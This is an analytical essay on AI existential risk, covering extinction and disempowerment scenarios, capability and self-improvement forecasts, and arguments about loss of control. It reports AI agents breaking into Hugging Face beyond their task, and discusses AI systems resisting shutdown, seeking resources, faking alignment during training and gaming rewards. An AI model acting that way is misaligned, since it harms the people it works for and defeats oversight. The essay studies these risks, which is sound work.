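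The team concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had extinction as its objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade or deceive people into helping it, and could keep operating once nobody was left to maintain it. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally, and that it is not absurd to say AI could one day kill everyone. But he believes extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development because he thinks people should not give up its likely benefits, which they care a great deal about, to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends measures that would also help against other dangers: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety.

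The study is valuable because it replaces a vague fear with specific obstacles to extinction. But extinction is a stricter test than existential catastrophe, because a few thousand survivors might keep the species going and still never rebuild a civilisation. The report notes that a much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The finding that each method would probably fail alone does not rule out a combination succeeding. The report gives the example of an attacker using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

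A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, raised a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they take over. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants. The group argued that an AI system that gained control of humanity in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time. It also asked why a superintelligence would use only the three methods that RAND examined.

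A commenter replied that the Observatory had not offered a concrete alternative method. The Dutch example also omits the army that had already invaded, and an AI system would need some equivalent. But the Observatory's objection weakens two of RAND's conditions. People who had surrendered could keep the power stations running, so the AI system would not need to manage without people at first. It also would not need to aim for extinction from the beginning. RAND's finding that extinction requires intent is convincing for the three methods it studied, but it does not extend to every way people might lose control.

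### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The scenarios so far mostly involve one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the idea that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in this way. One example is Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which help it acquire factories and power supplies, until nothing can stop it from using up everything people need to live.

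She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The two differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it builds up:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local damage |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Along particular connections between parts of society |
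| Development | Each gain in power makes the next one easier | Separate problems interact and reduce the capacity to recover |

In her illustration, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

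Kasirzadeh's scenario makes it hard to treat today's harms and existential risk as entirely separate, as both camps in the public debate often do. A deepfake or an insecure refrigerator could never kill everybody, but either could help create the conditions for a bad month to become a permanent collapse. The argument is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not that people could not recover, and after COVID-19 they largely did. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore well supported as an account of how AI could make a catastrophe larger, but much less so of how it could make one existential.

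### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow route that does not require a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need human work to function. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by doing work that somebody needs.

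If AI systems could do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human workers and managers would lose business to those that did not. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a profession that AI might soon take over, so human expertise would become scarcer and the case for using AI stronger. Wages, and spending by people who live on them, would make up a shrinking share of the economy.

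This can happen while everyone gets richer. For example, workers might receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%, they receive 100 units out of 1,000. They can buy two-thirds more than before, but companies have far less reason to care what workers want.

Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state that taxes AI profits to today's oil states, which can often ignore their citizens because their revenue comes from oil. If machines also do the work of the police and the army, the government doesn't have to worry that its own forces will refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out laws.

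The paper describes a similar safeguard in culture. Beliefs that severely harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, a harmful belief could keep spreading even as it ruins the people who hold it.

When a government tries to restrain a runaway economy, each remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. So people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and public opinion, even if no AI system disobeys an instruction.

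In the last step, people who had been living comfortably could be in danger. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop maintaining things that only humans need. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction without anyone wanting it, whereas RAND's scenarios require intent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and such conflicts have often changed the direction of technology. Events in 2026 give this some support. American opinion turned against data centres, and a senator planned a bill to ban superintelligence, long before AI had displaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition to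 wear it down.

How much resistance could achieve probably depends on timing, because strikes and elections are much weaker once employers and governments no longer need people. Among oil states, Norway offers some hope because it remained a democracy after becoming rich on oil, though it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work. Each part of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible. The claim that people could never reverse it, which is what would make the outcome existential, is much more speculative.

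### How much time each outcome leaves

People can learn from a recoverable disaster. A cyberattack that left a country without power for a month would probably lead to stricter rules, much as plane crashes have led to safer aircraft. Waiting for such a disaster would be a bad way to make policy, but safeguards adopted afterward could still prevent another.

Nobody could learn from extinction or a permanent seizure of power and try again, so safeguards have to be in force before the first failure. The deadline may also come long before anyone dies. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI system that had secured permanent control would be under no time pressure. If it killed everyone fifty years later, the last chance to prevent the extinction would have passed when people lost control. Likewise, a dictatorship would have to be restrained before it replaced its human soldiers.

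Gradual outcomes may leave less time to act than their small, correctable early harm suggests, because the point of no return could pass without anybody noticing. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. Voters would see their pay going up while they still had the power to change course.

Sahoo (2026) claims in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that disempowerment would already be irreversible by the time it became visible. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they can formally contest AI decisions and give more attention to high-impact issues. These figures illustrate how safeguards might delay the loss without preventing it, but they depend on the model's assumptions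 and can't be used to predict when the loss would happen.

Kasirzadeh recommends central control and emergency plans for sudden catastrophes, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. She also recommends a network of bodies to watch for gradual catastrophes, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread from bank to bank. She acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which early signals would show that society was approaching a critical threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. Nobody knows what level of any of these would be dangerous. But statisticians can detect a slow decline in human influence only by comparing new figures with earlier ones, so they would have to start collecting them while people still hold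 most of that influence.

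## How fast the models are improving, and whether AI can speed its own development

The second premise in the argument for urgency is that systems able to cause an existential catastrophe may arrive within years. Nobody knows exactly what such a system would need to be able to do, so forecasters cannot directly measure how far away it is. Instead, they extrapolate from measures of general ability, then ask whether progress will be faster than they projected once AI systems do AI research.

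### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known of these measures. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for each one. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, not the model's own running time, which is often much shorter.

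A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Putting both values into the formula gives b ≈ 0.58, a shallow curve on which the model would still succeed at about 43 per cent of tasks that take a person eight hours. An error of seven percentage points in the measured success rate could therefore move the horizon from five hours to eight. METR's upper estimate for this model was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

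| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Most of these values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, and from its later updates. The figure for o1 comes from the older tasks, as reported in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the most capable models are now at about that level.

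Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about three months to seven. Chan and colleagues note that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, puts the longer-term doubling time at about six and a half months. The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, which is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

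Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time they assume. If the horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every seven months, it would reach about six working weeks by mid-2028. Doubling every four months would take it to about ten months of work, and doubling every three months to about four years. Chan and colleagues' tentative date of mid-2028 for automating months-long research projects assumes that the faster recent trend continues.

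### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As the explanatory notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe, the method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model does not have to take every test. In the simplest form, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

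score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch's statisticians find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published results together.

The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that progress sped up around April 2024 and has continued at 14 or 15 points a year since. By this measure, publicly released models have improved quickly and fairly steadily, with little sign of further acceleration in 2026. The pattern may differ for models that companies keep for their own use.

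Neither the index nor the time horizon measures danger. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to check, whereas an AI system trying to escape human control would face people who resist it and mistakes it could not undo. A programmer whose assistant succeeds half the time can try again, but an attacker who had to complete ten such tasks in a row without failing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The biology studies from February 2026 found a similar gap between what models helped novices do on a computer and in a laboratory.

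Danger can also grow without any rise in the scores, for example when a company gives its agents wider access to real computer systems. But the scores are still relevant to the premise about arrival. A system that cannot finish a month-long project is unlikely to outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it, and that source of safety disappears as scores rise.

### How automated research could feed on itself

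Extrapolation assumes that the causes of past progress will continue at a similar rate. Recursive self-improvement could break this assumption, because each generation of AI systems would enlarge the effective research workforce that builds the next. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods for existing chips, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Better hardware usually takes years because companies must first build factories and data centres.

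The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ today. The calculation assumes that systems as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as current ones do. If the first such systems are much more expensive, the workforce will be smaller in proportion.

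A large workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because ideas get harder to find. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose r is 2 and AI systems do all the research. When cumulative research doubles, software capability doubles twice, so the automated workforce becomes four times as large. The next doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work, but with four times the workforce it takes half the time, and each later doubling again takes half as long as the one before. If r is only ½, the workforce grows by a factor of about 1.4 while the work doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before and progress slows. At r = 1, the workforce and the work both double, so progress continues at a constant rate.

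Chan and colleagues express this in an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the effective research labour. The exponent λ describes how much more progress a larger workforce makes at any one time, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Under full automation, E is proportional to A because better software means more or better automated researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently r is greater than 1.

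Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce makes progress 2^1.40 ≈ 2.6 times as quickly, but the next doubling requires 2^1.01 ≈ 2.0 times as much progress. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

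Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate at which software improvements alone have doubled training efficiency. The second would take 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings the growth rate would be more than ten times its starting value, and the total time would be

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At ten times today's speed, a year's worth of progress would take 5.2 weeks. The 17 months begin when AI systems have taken over all AI research, which has not happened yet.

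### How far to trust the projection

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 covers only the central estimates. The 90 per cent credible intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress fading away.

The estimates also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on larger training runs, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research labour, which could bias their result in either direction.

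The estimate of 1.40 for λ is especially doubtful. Standard theory puts λ at 1 or below, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which is hard to believe of any real laboratory. If λ were 1 and r still averaged about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That change is modest, so the projection depends much more on whether r exceeds 1 than on the exact exponents.

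Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the later part of the curve, where A becomes infinite on a particular date if λ is greater than β. With the numbers above, that date is about 19 months after full automation and only two months after the tenfold mark. Nobody in the debate expects a literal infinity, and Chan and colleagues note that computational and physical limits would prevent one. But Ord shows that the runaway shape comes partly from the choice of equation. If the rate of change were A log A instead of a power of A, A would still grow faster than exponentially but would never become infinite.

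Ord argues that the deciding factor is the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. The runaway curve requires this time to approach zero. If it stays fixed, no improvement per trip, however large, can produce the curve. This is a serious difficulty for the 17-month projection, because by the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks, while training runs can take three months or more. Either each run would have to deliver several doublings at once, or engineers would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention the second possibility and say it is unclear how far it can go.

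Ord also points out that models of this kind usually measure efficiency, or how much work a given stock of chips can do. They describe an explosion in the quantity of labour, which may not be an explosion of intelligence. A hundred million competent researchers might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would. But research that makes AI systems cleverer, and not just cheaper to run, could produce faster progress than the equations allow.

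### Bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues concede three other frictions besides diminishing returns: limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time, such as long training runs.

Computing power may be the most important of these constraints. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if the experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power limits progress much less. Chan and colleagues say they need more data to settle which is true.

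Rising revenue could also loosen the constraint, though more slowly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Companies can spend that revenue on chips, but the pace is limited by how fast manufacturers can make the chips and how fast power stations can be built.

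Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how an acceleration could start and then stall. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them, they can cut the total by at most half. Likewise, if the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work that are easy to check, and progress then slows until AI can improve the rest.

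They also separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. AI systems could become extremely good at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at medicine, negotiation or running a factory. This narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, since the easily checked tasks probably include much of coding, but it would do much less to hasten a system that could control factories and armies.

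Their paper is the most direct attempt to test whether the loop can already sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the response of research productivity to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay constant. For the product to exceed 1 on the available data, each additional point on the Epoch index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since companies launched coding agents.

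By that calculation, no self-sustaining acceleration was under way in September 2026. The authors call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the 9 per cent comes from reports of how much faster AI makes engineers work, which are among the weakest data in the field. They think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. Under their definitions, a company could hand all its research to AI systems and still see progress slow down, if ideas became harder to find faster than the systems improved.

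### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on how much AI already contributes to AI development comes from the companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* collects the latest figures. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company was merging into its codebase. It also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve it. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday.

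All of these are self-reports, and they measure how much work AI does, not how fast progress is. Thomas Kwa, giving a personal view that he says others at METR do not share, explains that the two can differ widely when coding has to wait for other work. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half deciding what to test, even instant coding can at most double what gets done. Anthropic has found that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. Eliminating the wait could make those sessions up to five times as fast, which gives the company a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

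Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These were informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier asked exactly what Anthropic's survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) similarly concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusions.

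OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports, according to Chan and colleagues, that AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. If he is right, rising benchmark scores have not yet brought a comparable improvement in the work that matters for the feedback loop. OpenAI may still gain speed by using far more agents on the tasks they can already do.

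### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside organisation, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted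 for about 80 per cent of it.

Anthropic's account had been more cautious. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true factor might plausibly have been higher than two.

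The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because if AI is responsible for 80 per cent of a doubling, it contributes a factor of about 1.8, which is close to Anthropic's private estimate. The main difference is over what the company told the public. METR, an outside reviewer, judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sceptics often assume the opposite, that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products.

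METR's finding is weaker because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

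METR points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known site, reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers.

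Not all of the acceleration came from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in the spring, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and confidently attributed the gains it could identify to human research. People who make little use of AI can also happen to have several good ideas close together, and a year of such luck would look like a faster trend.

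Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, it describes a doubling of speed, which would fit a year's progress into six months. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense would require the speed to keep rising. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

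The finding also affects Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress attributable to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed by November. Anthropic has said it may soon meet that threshold.

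### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had separate questions on "weakly general AI" and a "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, in April and May.

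| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

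A system can satisfy the weaker Metaculus definition by passing a particular set of tests, including an old video game. The stronger definition adds a robotics task, assembling a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date it is met even if AI had transformed research. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that proves difficult for AI could delay the date. The institute's forecast dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance, and the dates would be later without the assumption.

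The definitions explain only part of the gap. If an intelligence explosion happened in 2027, AI would probably outperform professionals in most desk work within a few years, so the AI Futures Project and the median expert cannot both be right. They differ on whether the feedback loop will overcome its bottlenecks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but a company's target for its own product deserves less weight than a forecast.

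Recent forecasts have more often underestimated progress, as the Brookings commentary of July 2025 did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi also calculates that a doubling by autumn 2026 is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 that many readers considered extreme. The Forecasting Research Institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

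Past forecasts also give reason for caution about predictions of rapid progress. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The AI Futures Project had itself moved away from 2027 before returning to it, hence the words "After All" in the title of its November update. Forecasters who were right about benchmarks are also untested on an intelligence explosion, because none has happened.

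## Whether highly capable systems could escape human control

Fast progress would be much less dangerous if developers could reliably control whatever they built. The argument for urgency assumes that they could not do so with present methods. The case for that assumption mostly concerns why an AI system with an ordinary goal might try to gain influence over people, and whether anyone would notice and stop it in time.

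### Instrumental convergence

Suppose someone gives a very capable AI agent the goal of proving theorems. More computers would help it prove more theorems, and being switched off would stop it from proving any, so it has reasons to acquire computers and to avoid being switched off. An agent meant to cure a disease or run a shop would have the same reasons. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example from Atari games, where an agent has to avoid dying whether its goal is to finish the game or just to explore it.

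Loss of control would differ from most industrial accidents because a capable AI agent with a reason to keep its power might try to spread and to hinder the people containing it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) draws the contrast with contamination from a nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to obstruct the cleanup.

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the intuition into theorems. They measure the power an agent has in a situation s by how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

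Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in situation s, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect by acting as well as possible from there. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite when rewards in the very distant future still count.

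For example, an agent might be able to shut down and remain in that state permanently, or stay on and then settle in any of three other states. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so if the agent gives enough weight to the long run, staying on is better in three cases out of four. Turner and his co-authors prove more generally that when one choice leaves open all the kinds of future that another does, plus others, most ways of assigning the rewards favour the first choice.

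### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, attempted a careful step-by-step argument from this idea to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold.

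| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
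| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, but did not change the figures for the individual steps.

His 40 per cent for the difficulty of alignment reflects doubt in both directions. He is worried because developers using current methods do not directly choose or understand a system's objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thinks that training strongly against any power-seeking developers can observe might help a great deal. A system could defeat such training by pretending to be better aligned than it is. He thinks this is possible but only under fairly specific conditions, because the system would have to care about being deployed, expect to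 gain from it and escape detection. Companies might also deploy a system they know to be unreliable because they are afraid of falling behind.

He doubts that failures would cause a trillion dollars of damage, mainly because he expects smaller ones first, which would give people a chance to respond. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so even failures on that scale would fall far short of disempowering humanity.

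The product is much less precise than it looks in the table. Carlsmith's lowest and highest plausible figures gave results of about 1 per cent and about 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. Multiplying many steps can also make the total artificially low, because people hesitate to give any one step a very high probability. To check for this, he tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which gives 4.6 per cent. But he was already used to his original numbers, so this is a weak test. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, which biases his estimate upward.

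The first two steps look considerably safer now than they did in 2021, since companies are spending heavily to build agents that plan. Treating both as certain leaves

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent, without any change in his view of how hard alignment is. Carlsmith also noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive within ten years, researchers will have had much less time, which is a reason to raise the 40 per cent for difficulty.

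### How much the critics refute

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Carlsmith's steps on difficulty and power-seeking need a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence as people usually state it. The usual claim is that power would help with many different goals, which does not imply that many kinds of agent would actually pursue it. Even that would not be enough for the argument for catastrophe, which needs many kinds of agent to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this catastrophic goal pursuit.

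He uses himself as an example of these gaps. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Nearly everyone wants some money, but few people rob banks and almost nobody tries to take over the world.

Even if power is useful, this objection shows that it doesn't follow that a system will pursue it. A defender can answer that people refrain from seeking power because evolution and upbringing gave them other values, and that nobody has shown that AI systems will have them. Thorstad replies that the burden of proof lies on the person predicting catastrophe. Some misalignment is nearly inevitable, but it can be harmless, as it would be in a system that valued green tea slightly too highly.

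Most known failures of training are on that scale. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys in a game, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad argues that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, an example from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

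That exchange shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not that it is disposed to avoid one. What a model writes in answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what it will do during days of unsupervised work with a score at stake. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face even though they had acknowledged in their written reasoning that doing so was outside their task and unethical. This undercuts Thorstad's inference from understanding to good behaviour. It does not establish that AI systems would pursue catastrophic goals, since breaking into a company is a much smaller act than disempowering humanity.

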